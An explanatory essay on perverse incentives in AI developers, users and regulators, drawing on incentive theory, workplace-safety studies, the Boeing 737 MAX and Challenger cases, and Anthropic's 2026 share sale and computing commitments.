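# Perverse incentives in organisations that build, use and regulate AI: financial pressure, public fear and political exposure

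## What a perverse incentive is, with a worked example

A perverse incentive is a reward or penalty that leads an organisation to act against the aim it exists to serve. In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi wanted fewer rats and paid a bounty for every severed tail. Because the bounty required only a tail, rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats so that they could breed.

The same problem can arise with artificial intelligence (AI). Competent people who want safety may still work for organisations that make unsafe decisions. Three kinds of organisation matter here. Developers build AI models, and frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose ones. Many other organisations, such as hospitals, banks and retailers, use AI. Public authorities regulate AI and often use it to run services. Some organisations belong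 to more than one group. Amazon, for example, sells AI, invests in Anthropic and pushes its staff to use AI tools.

### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a classic 1975 management article, starts from the observation that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or pretend to, often to the near exclusion of everything else. Universities hope that professors will teach well but reward them mostly for publishing. Doctors risk a lawsuit if they miss an illness but seldom if they treat a healthy person, so a cautious doctor treats too much. The doctor's case is also an example of blame avoidance, which means choosing the option that is easiest to defend afterwards even when another has better expected results.

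Amazon recently wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week, according to Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times. It tracked their use on internal leaderboards that counted tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Some employees gave an in-house AI agent trivial tasks to raise their totals. Amazon said the figures would not count in performance reviews, but several employees believed managers were watching anyway, and one described the result as "perverse incentives". Amazon later dropped one of the rankings, Kirorank. heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, told staff it was started with good intentions but had raised the company's costs. Amazon said the dashboard had never been an official tool.

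An employee at Meta built a similar leaderboard. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reported that it ranked about 85,000 workers and recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta and Amazon both scrapped their tracking after staff had used AI for useless tasks. The damage was a computing bill, which is among the mildest harms a perverse incentive can cause. The scheme also had a reasonable purpose. Gil Luria, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, thought it unhealthy but pointed out that most people will not change how they work without a reward.

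Boettger and Greer (1994) raised a similar objection to Kerr in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*. They argued that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a seemingly inconsistent reward can be a sensible way to do so. A frontier developer could likewise argue that it rewards fast releases because the revenue pays for its safety research. So a mismatch between what an organisation rewards and what it hopes for is only a warning sign. To show that the incentive is perverse, one has to show that it leaves the organisation worse off, judged by all of its own aims together.

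### Costs to others and dangers to the organisation

Many perverse incentives begin with an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) gives the traditional example of a polluting factory. The owner pays for wages and materials but not for the neighbours' medical bills, so the factory produces more than it would if the owner paid for everything. Research, by contrast, benefits others by adding to what everyone knows. The company that pays for it collects only part of the value, so companies do too little research. The same applies to safety research that a company publishes.

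Economists have two standard answers. Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of harm they cause. Ronald Coase showed in 1960 that the parties could sometimes reach a solution by bargaining. For example, a landlord could pay the factory to pollute less. Helbling explains that such bargaining works only if property rights are clear, transaction costs are low and neither side knows much more than the other. Those conditions are hard to meet when the people at risk are the general public and a company holds the facts.

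An organisation also has to protect itself. *A theory of risk colonization* (Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell, 2006) distinguishes societal risks, which are threats to members of society and their environment, from institutional risks, which are threats to the regulator or to the legitimacy of its rules and methods. Merkelsen's *Institutional Risk* defines institutional risk slightly differently, as the risk that a regulator will miss its organisational and policy objectives. The idea also applies to companies, where institutional risk means danger to the firm's money, reputation or licence to operate.

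Rothstein set out the mechanism in a short article for the magazine of the London School of Economics' Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation (CARR, 2006). Regulation always fails somewhere, because regulators work with uncertainty, limited resources and firms that do not comply. Under loose scrutiny, such failures could go unnoticed for years, as happened in the early 1990s when British authorities failed to enforce controls on mad cow disease in abattoirs. Tighter audit exposes failures, and each one threatens the regulator. The regulator then begins to manage that threat alongside the original danger, and steps that reduce one may not reduce the other. In one of Rothstein's examples, local councils took down hanging flower baskets to protect themselves from lawsuits, although the baskets had caused no accidents.

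Rothstein did not think this always does harm, since fear of exposure may also lead a regulator to make sounder decisions. He called the theory an idealised model and noted that real scrutiny is patchier than the model assumes. His cases illustrate the mechanism but do not measure how often it operates.

### Money, fear and politics

Three pressures can widen the gap between what is good for an organisation and what is good for everyone.

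Financialisation is the growing influence of investors, share prices and financial targets on how a company is run. For example, a family bakery might be sold to an investment fund and start cutting its cleaning hours towards the end of each quarter. *Making sense of financialization* (van der Zwan, 2014) discusses three meanings of the word: a new way for whole economies to accumulate wealth, the rise of shareholder value as a guide for companies, and the spread of finance into everyday life. The second is the one that matters for decisions inside a company. Rabinovich and Reddy (2023) describe it as a form of governance in which the share price and returns to shareholders become the key measure of success. They mostly avoid the phrase "corporate financialization" because writers apply it to both causes and their effects.

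A moral panic is a surge of public alarm that is out of proportion to the evidence for the supposed threat. A school that bans a card game because of one rumour about gambling is responding to a small moral panic. People often dispute the label because judging an alarm excessive requires some knowledge of the real danger. That knowledge may not exist yet for a new technology, so people who call an alarm a panic can turn out to be wrong.

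Political exposure is how much officials, legislators or parties can reward or punish an organisation for what it does or says. A town museum that depends on a yearly council grant is highly exposed, and its director may drop an exhibition that would annoy the councillors.

### An illustration: one more month of testing

The following example uses invented figures. A company has finished a new AI model and could spend another month testing it. The month would cost the company $200 million and cut the chance of a serious failure from 2% to 1%. A failure would cost $50 billion, of which the company would bear $5 billion and other people the rest.

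The value of testing is the fall in the chance of failure multiplied by the loss a failure would cause. For society that is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, well above the cost. For the company it is 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million. The company would be spending $200 million to save $50 million, so it releases the model.

Testing is worthwhile for society when Δp × L > C, where Δp is the fall in the chance of failure, L is the total loss and C is the cost of testing. The company instead compares Δp × s × L with C, where s is its share of the loss. Here s is 10%. The company would choose to test only if its share exceeded 40% of the loss, or $20 billion.

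The sum leaves out what users lose by waiting a month for a useful product. If that loss exceeded $300 million, releasing the model at once would be right for society too. The rest of the example assumes that it does not.

The table shows how the company's decision changes as each pressure enters. Testing is worth $500 million to society in every row.

| Situation | Value of testing to the company | Cost of testing to the company | Decision |
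|---|---|---|---|
| The company bears $5 billion of the loss | $50 million | $200 million | Release |
| The company bears the whole $50 billion | $500 million | $200 million | Test |
| The company bears the whole loss but faces a funding deadline | $500 million | $600 million | Release |
| The company bears $5 billion, and public alarm would cost it $20 billion more | $250 million | $200 million | Test |
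| The company bears $5 billion, and delay would lose it a $300 million government contract | $50 million | $500 million | Release |

The funding deadline raises the cost of delay. Suppose that investors will put in money only if the model is on sale by the end of the month, and that missing the date would bring the cost of testing to $600 million. Testing would then be worthwhile for the company only if it expected a failure to cost it more than $60 billion, which is more than all the damage the failure would do. Even a company that bore the whole loss would therefore release the model without testing. Yet much of the extra $400 million is no loss to society, because investors who turn this company down can put their money somewhere else. Making the company pay for all the harm it causes, the textbook cure for an externality, would therefore not be enough here.

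Public fear raises the company's expected losses from harms that people can see. If a failure would put a named victim on the evening news, the company expects to lose customers on top of its other costs, and testing becomes worth the money. Fear then pushes the company towards the choice that is better for everyone, but only for faults that would make the news. A different fault might do the same $50 billion of damage slowly, spread over millions of people who never learn the cause, and the company would still skip the tests. Fear can also lead the company to spend too much on testing. If a frightening fault would cost society only $1 billion but would cost the company $25 billion in lost business, the company would spend $200 million on tests that are worth $10 million to society.

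Politics adds penalties that are unrelated to harm. Say a minister has promised a service built on the new model and will cancel a $300 million contract if the service is late. The penalty for delay is the same whether the chance of failure is 2% or 20%. Political penalties can also encourage caution, as when legislators threaten a company over a harmless product that their voters dislike.

### What "irrational" means here

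The people in this company may all be behaving sensibly. The head of engineering has a bonus that depends on the launch date. The finance director knows what the investors want. The leader of the safety team has lost two arguments this year and is saving the next one for a more serious problem. The chief executive expects a rival to release a similar model anyway. "Irrational" here describes the result for the organisation, which defeats its own aim, not the intelligence or motives of its staff.

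Whether the incentive is perverse depends on the organisation's aim. A company that exists only to make money, and that releases the model because testing is unprofitable, has not defeated its own aim. It has created an externality, which is a problem for everyone else. The incentive is perverse in the strict sense when safety or public benefit is part of the organisation's declared purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both declare such a purpose, and every safety regulator has one.

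A bad outcome can also come from honest error or bad luck. If the company's engineers had believed, on the best evidence they had, that another month of tests would find nothing, releasing the model would have been a factual mistake that better information would have prevented. Better information would not change the decision of the company in the example, which knows the odds and releases anyway. A company that runs the tests can still have bad luck, because it faces a 1% chance of failure, but the decision to test is a good one even if the failure comes. A company that skips the tests will avoid failure 98 times out of 100, so outsiders can learn little from a clean record about how it makes decisions.

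In real cases, errors are harder to separate from the effects of incentives, because incentives affect what people find out. A team that loses its bonus if the launch slips has less reason to look for faults, and its failure to find them will later look like an honest mistake.

### Market failure in AI safety

In the real AI industry, market failures are one of four groups of obstacles to managing the risks of general-purpose AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The other three are gaps in scientific understanding, unequal access to information and weak coordination between institutions. The report reviews research on general-purpose AI, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

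Their account starts from the same gap between private and social cost. Private companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace, and many of the possible harms from AI fall on third parties. Their example is a system that lets people create intimate images of someone without that person's consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. It is also unclear how well existing liability law can deal with these harms.

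Bengio and colleagues are cautious about much of this, writing that market dynamics "may" create a mismatch and that companies "may" lack sufficient incentives. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures without being legally required to. A company that cared only about its own share of the loss would have less reason to do that. Evidence on whether those measures work in the long run is limited.

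The pressure also affects the other two kinds of organisation. Bengio and colleagues note that incentives for governments and other organisations to deploy AI quickly can leave little room to study its effects on people or to put safeguards in place. Governments that see AI as economically and strategically important may also hesitate to impose safety measures that would slow their own industry, particularly if they think other countries are not doing the same. Better evidence about the risks would help with many of the problems in Bengio and colleagues' report, but they expect misaligned incentives to persist even where that evidence is available.

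## Financial pressure and safety in other industries

Long before anyone sold AI models, researchers studied how financial pressure affects safety in industries where they could count injuries, recalls and deaths. Much of that work draws on a simple idea about pay.

### Paying for the part of a job that can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, argued that many employees earn a fixed wage, even when the employer could measure some of what they produce, because most jobs contain several tasks and some are much easier to measure than others. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests miss. Kerr had collected examples of this kind in the 1970s, and Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out the mathematics behind them.

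Take a factory worker who puts effort t₁ into output and effort t₂ into safety, such as checking the guards on a machine. The employer can count output, with some error, but cannot measure safety. The worker earns a fixed sum β plus α for each unit of measured output, and chooses t₁ and t₂ to make this as large as possible:

αt₁ + β − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ²

C is the personal cost of the effort, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance of the error in measuring output. Luck affects measured output, so a bonus makes the wage uncertain, and the last term accounts for this. Neither β nor the last term depends on effort, so the worker's choice depends only on αt₁ − C(t₁, t₂).

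The worker adds effort to output until one more unit would cost as much as the bonus it earns. Safety earns no bonus, so the worker adds effort there only until it starts to feel like a burden. That is usually more than zero, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point. If the employer then raises α, effort on output goes up. The change in safety effort is

dt₂/dα = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

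The subscripts mark second derivatives. C₁₂ measures how much harder an extra unit of safety effort becomes when the worker does more production. The denominator is positive because each extra unit of effort is more tiring than the last. Safety effort therefore falls whenever C₁₂ is positive, that is, when the two tasks compete for the same time and attention.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Let C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 3t₁ − 3t₂, where t₁ is effort on output, t₂ is effort on safety, and the last two terms are the satisfaction the worker gets from the job. On a fixed wage, the worker puts 2 units of effort into each task. With a bonus of 1.5 per unit of output effort, output effort rises to 4 and safety effort falls to 1. With a bonus of 3, output effort rises to 6 and safety effort falls to zero, even though the worker has nothing against safety.

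An employer who understands this will set a lower bonus. In the model the best rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of effort on output and on safety. The top of the fraction is the value of the extra output minus the value of the safety work it displaces. In the example above, if a unit of safety effort is worth twice as much as a unit of output effort, the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved a stronger result. If the worker can move effort freely between the tasks, and the job is worthless without the unmeasured one, a fixed wage is best even for a worker who does not mind risk.

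They also suggested that an employer could give the measurable tasks to one person and the unmeasurable ones to another, or restrict what people do instead of paying them to do the right thing. The problem also depends on the sign of C₁₂. When careful work makes production easier, for example because a well-kept machine breaks down less, C₁₂ is negative and a bonus for output also improves safety.

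A chief executive whose pay and job depend on earnings is in much the same position as the factory worker. Investors see earnings every three months but have little way to tell how well the company maintains its equipment.

### What finance executives admit to

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20 for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*. Of those surveyed, 78% said they would give up long-term value to keep earnings smooth, meaning without ups and downs. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target. Graham and colleagues attributed this to the stock market's severe reaction when a company misses its target.

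Rajgopal told Duke's Fuqua School of Business, in *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, that finance chiefs dislike the system but are "forced to play the game or risk losing their jobs". The survey recorded what executives said they would do. It had no question about safety, and the closest item on its list was maintenance. To find out whether people get hurt, researchers had to match company accounts with injury records.

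### Injuries and earnings targets

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used injury reports that American workplaces sent to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. The data included more than 35,000 yearly reports from workplaces belonging to 868 companies between 2002 and 2011. They compared companies whose earnings matched analysts' forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share with companies that missed the forecast or beat it by more. Companies in the first group are the most likely to have strained to reach the forecast.

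Injury rates were 5% to 15% higher in companies that only just met analysts' earnings forecasts. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* gives medians of 4.24 injuries per 100 employees in these companies and 3.69 in the others. Caskey and Ozel found signs of two causes, heavier workloads and cuts to safety spending. Production per employee was higher in the companies under pressure, and injuries rose with it. Injuries also rose as discretionary spending fell, but this is an indirect measure because companies do not report safety spending separately.

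This design cannot prove that earnings pressure caused the injuries, because companies were not randomly assigned to narrow or comfortable margins. The pattern does rule out some simple alternatives, such as that badly run companies have both poor profits and more accidents. If that were the full explanation, companies that missed their forecasts would have had the most injuries, and they did not. The difference was also smaller where injuries cost the company more. Among the companies under pressure, injury rates were more than 6% lower at workplaces with a large union presence and 4.8% lower in states with high insurance premiums for workers' compensation. Companies that relied on government contracts, for which buyers check safety records, also had fewer injuries.

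Attention from the stock market can go with safer work. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts. Those companies also invested more in safety and more often wrote safety clauses into their chief executives' contracts. An analyst who asks about accidents makes safety a little more visible to investors, which a narrow earnings target does not, and the multitask model would predict that safety improves as a result.

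### Debt, injuries and recalls

A company can also be under pressure because it is short of money. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied more than 25,000 workplaces at 2,251 American companies from 2002 to 2009. They argued that safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and serious accidents are rare, which makes those benefits hard to demonstrate to investors.

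Cohn and Wardlaw's first test followed the same workplaces over time. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation (about 22% of its assets), injuries the following year were higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were higher by 6.5%. Future debt did not predict present injuries, which makes it less likely that accidents were driving companies into debt. A company's cash had no clear relation to injuries once they compared each workplace only with itself. They warned against treating this test as strong evidence of causation.

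They then looked for events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety, and found three:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In 2007 and 2008 credit markets froze, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due at that moment.
- Through the 2000s the oil price swung widely, changing the cash available to factories and other non-oil businesses owned by oil producers.

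In each case, Cohn and Wardlaw compared the change in injuries at affected workplaces with the change at similar unaffected ones. The results implied that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow would cut a company's injury rate by 8.4% to 11.9%. Any one of the three comparisons could mislead, and the oil test rested on only 150 workplaces owned by 19 companies. But different companies were affected each time, so a hidden cause would have had to produce the same pattern by coincidence in all three. This is better evidence of cause than the earnings study offers. By contrast, an older and smaller study by Filer and Golbe (2003) found fewer OSHA violations at companies with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw answered that it counted violations instead of injuries and did not follow individual workplaces over time.

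Financial pressure can also affect customers. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or closer to bankruptcy, were more likely to recall a product and had more frequent and more severe recalls. They too used sudden industry-wide falls in cash flow, along with debts that fell due as the financial crisis began, to separate the effect of financial pressure from that of bad management.

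However, a recall requires both a fault and a decision to announce it. Notre Dame's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* reports that the first carmaker in a cluster of recalls can suffer a stock-market penalty up to 67% larger than those that follow. This gives each carmaker a reason to wait. If companies in financial trouble wait longer than others, recall counts understate their faults. This problem affects injury records less, and death records least.

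### Nursing homes under private equity

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied what happened when such firms bought American nursing homes. Their data covered about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, including 1,674 that private equity firms bought. The data also covered 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. They counted deaths during the stay or in the 90 days after it.

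In a simple before-and-after comparison with homes that were not sold, the death rate at sold homes rose by an extra 0.3 percentage points, a small effect equal to about 2% of the average. But the new owners had also begun to admit healthier patients, who are cheaper to look after, and this would hide any harm.

Gupta and colleagues dealt with this by comparing patients who went to a private equity home because it was close with similar patients who lived closer to another home. Patients tend to choose a home nearby, and living near a private equity home has little to do with how ill someone is. By this method, private equity ownership raised the death rate by 11%. An earlier draft, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, put the increase at 10%, or 20,150 deaths over twelve years.

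The staffing changes fit the multitask model. Nursing assistants, who wash patients and help them move about, worked 3% fewer hours per patient-day. The homes hired more registered nurses, who handle the most medical parts of care, and quality did not appear to fall for the sickest patients. The extra deaths were mainly among patients at lower risk. Interest payments rose by more than 200%, and quality fell mainly in homes with larger debts and other liabilities.

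The distance method accounts well for how patients end up in particular homes, but less well for how private equity firms chose which homes to buy. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that some homes the firms passed over might have benefited from a sale. Some patients did slightly better under the new owners. Huang and Bowblis (2019) used a similar method in an earlier study of five chains in Ohio and found little decline in quality, though they did not look at deaths.

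### Buyouts that made work safer

Debt and hard financial targets do not always damage safety. Private equity buyouts bring both, but workplaces became safer after the buyouts studied in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020). The paper compared 13,452 workplaces belonging to 244 stock-market companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007 with workplaces of similar size in the same industries. From the four years before a buyout to the four years after it, yearly injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees, or 11.1% to 15.0% of the earlier rate.

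Surprise OSHA inspections also found violations less often after buyouts, which suggests that companies had not just stopped reporting injuries. The job cuts were mostly at safer sites, so the owners had not just closed the dangerous ones. But buyers choose their targets, so this comparison cannot rule out that they picked companies that were about to improve.

This result is more consistent with the earlier ones than it first appears. Injuries fell less after buyouts that used more debt, which fits Cohn and Wardlaw's findings. They fell more at companies that many analysts had followed and that fast-trading investors had owned. This suggests that leaving the stock market may have relieved some short-term pressure, although Cohn and colleagues call this speculative. Similarly, Gilje and Wittry (2022) found in *Is Public Equity Deadly?* that safety in American coal mines got worse under companies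 listed on the stock market, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most.

The other difference is who pays for an accident. When a factory worker is injured, the owner loses working time and faces higher insurance premiums. A poor safety record may also make the company harder to sell. In a nursing home, the government provides about 75% of the revenue, and a confused or frightened patient cannot judge the care. The factory owner therefore bears a larger share of the loss than the nursing home owner. In the release-or-test example, whether the company ran its tests depended on that share. A demanding owner can improve safety if accidents are expensive for the owner, but can damage it otherwise.

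### The Boeing 737 MAX

These studies report averages, so they cannot show how pressure affected a particular decision. Boeing's internal records on the 737 MAX do show this, and investigators published thousands of pages of them after two of the planes crashed. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic majority staff after an 18-month investigation.

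In December 2010 Boeing's rival Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines. The following summer American Airlines, which had been buying only from Boeing, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but within weeks it decided instead to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The resulting plane, the 737 MAX, was the 12th derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

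An updated aircraft is cheaper for airlines if their pilots need little new training to fly it. Boeing set out to ensure that pilots of the previous 737 would need only a short computer course, and no simulator time, to fly the 737 MAX. In its contract with Southwest Airlines, it promised a discount of $1 million on every MAX if regulators required simulator training. It advertised the reduced training in 2014, about two years before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided what training to require.

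The new engines were larger and sat further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push it down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could force the nose down repeatedly even when it was not too high.

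The committee's staff found that Boeing employees had several warnings and did not pass them on:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.
- In 2013 employees noted at a meeting that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and more training. They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.
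- In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS so that it could act at low speeds and move the tail much further. The 737's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA officials responsible for training agreed without knowing about the change.

The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. It had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf, and in an internal survey in 2016, 39% of those who replied said they had perceived undue pressure. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157 more people. In both crashes,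 a false reading from one sensor had set off MCAS.

JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure among the five main factors in the committee's report, along with faulty design assumptions and a culture of concealment. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the chairs' summary, blames Boeing's engineers for faulty assumptions, its managers for a lack of openness and the FAA for grossly inadequate oversight. Indonesia's accident investigators also found faults outside Boeing, including a badly calibrated replacement sensor and poor maintenance records at the airline.

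In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States if the company kept to the agreement for three years. A jury later acquitted Forkner, the only person prosecutors charged. The victims' families' lawyer recounts in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight on January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire. Investigators found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place.

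Prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. The Justice Department then made a new deal and asked to drop the case, and O'Connor granted the request in November 2025. Under the new deal, Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025). O'Connor said that the deal did not secure the accountability needed for passengers' safety, but that he had no authority to refuse it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal on March 31. In May it declined to rehear the families' appeals, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026). Civil claims have continued separately. In one, a jury awarded $29 million to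 the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

### Did share buybacks cause the crashes?

Many critics trace the 737 MAX crashes to Boeing's focus on its share price. Boeing spent about $43 billion buying back its own shares from 2013 to 2019. Buybacks tend to raise a company's share price by reducing the number of shares in circulation. The economists William Lazonick and Mustafa Erdem Sakinç argued in *The American Prospect* in 2019 that Boeing had enriched shareholders with money it could have spent on a safer aircraft.

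The timing does not fit the simplest version of this claim. Boeing bought back almost no shares from 2009 to 2012, and it decided to re-engine the 737 in August 2011. It chose the older design because Airbus had a head start and a new aircraft would have taken years longer. The company would have been losing the same orders if a family or a government had owned it. Boeing made the 2016 decisions during years of heavy buybacks, but a company that can give shareholders billions of dollars a year is not short of cash, so the mechanism Cohn and Wardlaw found does not apply either. The most important repair would also have cost little, because the second sensor was already on the aircraft. After the crashes, Boeing changed the software to compare the two sensors.

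It is harder to dismiss the broader claim that decades of attention to financial targets, particularly after Boeing merged with its rival McDonnell Douglas in 1997, shifted influence from engineers to managers. The House committee's report has a section on how the merger changed the company's culture, and the coal-mine study suggests that stock-market ownership can have such an effect. But nobody can observe how Boeing would have changed without the merger, and the company had a strong reputation for engineering during its decades on the stock market before 1997.

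The evidence is much better for a narrower financial pressure, the wish to avoid simulator training. The notes of the 2013 meeting show employees choosing their words with the training requirement in mind. This is close to the multitask model, because the contract with Southwest gave the cost of training a dollar figure, while the danger of leaving pilots uninformed was not quantified. The incentive was perverse even for shareholders who cared only about money, because regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing roughly $20 billion.

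### Challenger and the gradual acceptance of danger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster expecting to find a similar trade of safety for money, but concluded that it had not happened. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings, which closed the joints of the booster rockets, had stiffened in the cold and let hot gas escape. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had argued against launching at such a low temperature. Managers at NASA, the American space agency, challenged them, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers.

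Vaughan spent years studying NASA's records and found, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), that its managers had followed the agency's rules and that many actions which later looked like violations were normal procedure. She rejected the usual explanation, that the managers knowingly took a risk because NASA needed to keep to its launch schedule to satisfy Congress and its customers.

Vaughan's explanation starts in 1981, when engineers found hot-gas damage to an O-ring after the second shuttle flight. The design did not allow for any damage. The engineers calculated that the seal had a wide margin of safety, noted that there was a second ring behind it, and judged the risk acceptable. When later flights came back with more damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Each step was small and supported by an analysis. After several years, everyone involved saw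 the damage as normal, though it would have alarmed them at the start. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

It also affected the argument on the evening before the launch. Thiokol's engineers had been certifying the seals as safe, so they now had to show why this launch was different. Their charts covered only flights with seal damage, and the link with temperature looked weak because one of those flights had been in warm weather. Nobody at the meeting, including the engineers who most wanted to stop the launch, had thought to add the flights without damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later added them, and the danger of cold became much clearer because nearly all of them had been in warm weather.

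Congress had given NASA less money than it asked for and expected frequent flights, and Vaughan thought this had shaped what everyone at the agency considered a reasonable way to work. She argued that the pressure influenced decisions through habits and beliefs, without anyone deciding to risk lives. Others give more weight to deliberate choice. The presidential commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. One of those managers had told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

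The two explanations call for different remedies. Raising the penalty for an accident changes the decision of a company that knows the risk and is willing to take it, like the one in the release-or-test example. It has much less effect on people who sincerely believe the chance of an accident is tiny. They need someone outside the group to reassess the evidence, or a rule that requires them to prove a launch is safe before it goes ahead.

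Investigators can sometimes tell the two apart from written records. People who knowingly trade safety for money have a reason to hide it, whereas NASA's engineers discussed the damaged seals openly in one flight review after another. In Boeing's records, the decision to play down MCAS looks like calculation, but the assumption that a pilot would react within four seconds looks more like what Vaughan describes, since it came from standard guidance that engineers had used for years without much question.

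The statistical studies cannot distinguish deliberate cuts to safety from gradual lapses. When injuries rise at a company that is struggling to meet its forecast, a manager may have cut the safety budget knowing that injuries would follow, or a supervisor may have skipped one inspection in a busy week, seen nothing go wrong, and skipped the next.

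## Financial pressure inside AI companies

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company sold about 1.1 billion new shares at $83 each, raising $91.6 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). It sold another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic has promised to spend more than seven times the total raised, nearly all of it on computing power.

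### How computing contracts affect testing time

AI developers need huge numbers of specialised chips, which they often buy or rent years ahead. Before selling shares to the public, a company must publish a prospectus describing its business and risks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026), Anthropic's final prospectus listed about $900.9 billion of committed spending, with about $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026.

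Some of these commitments can be cancelled or depend on conditions. Such contracts made up about $213.8 billion of the total when it stood at $895.4 billion, in an amendment earlier in November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). But some of the long contracts are "take-or-pay", so Anthropic must pay even for capacity it does not use. About $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, an average of roughly $105 billion a year.

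Anthropic has a good reason to sign long contracts for computing power, because buying it at short notice costs much more. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that this extra cost was the main reason for the company's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million. A long contract lowers the price but makes it harder to cut spending if sales are lower than expected.

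Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion. At that rate its annual revenue would be $68 billion, slightly less than the commitments due in the next 12 months and far less than the annual average through 2030. To meet its commitments, it needs either much higher sales or more money from investors.

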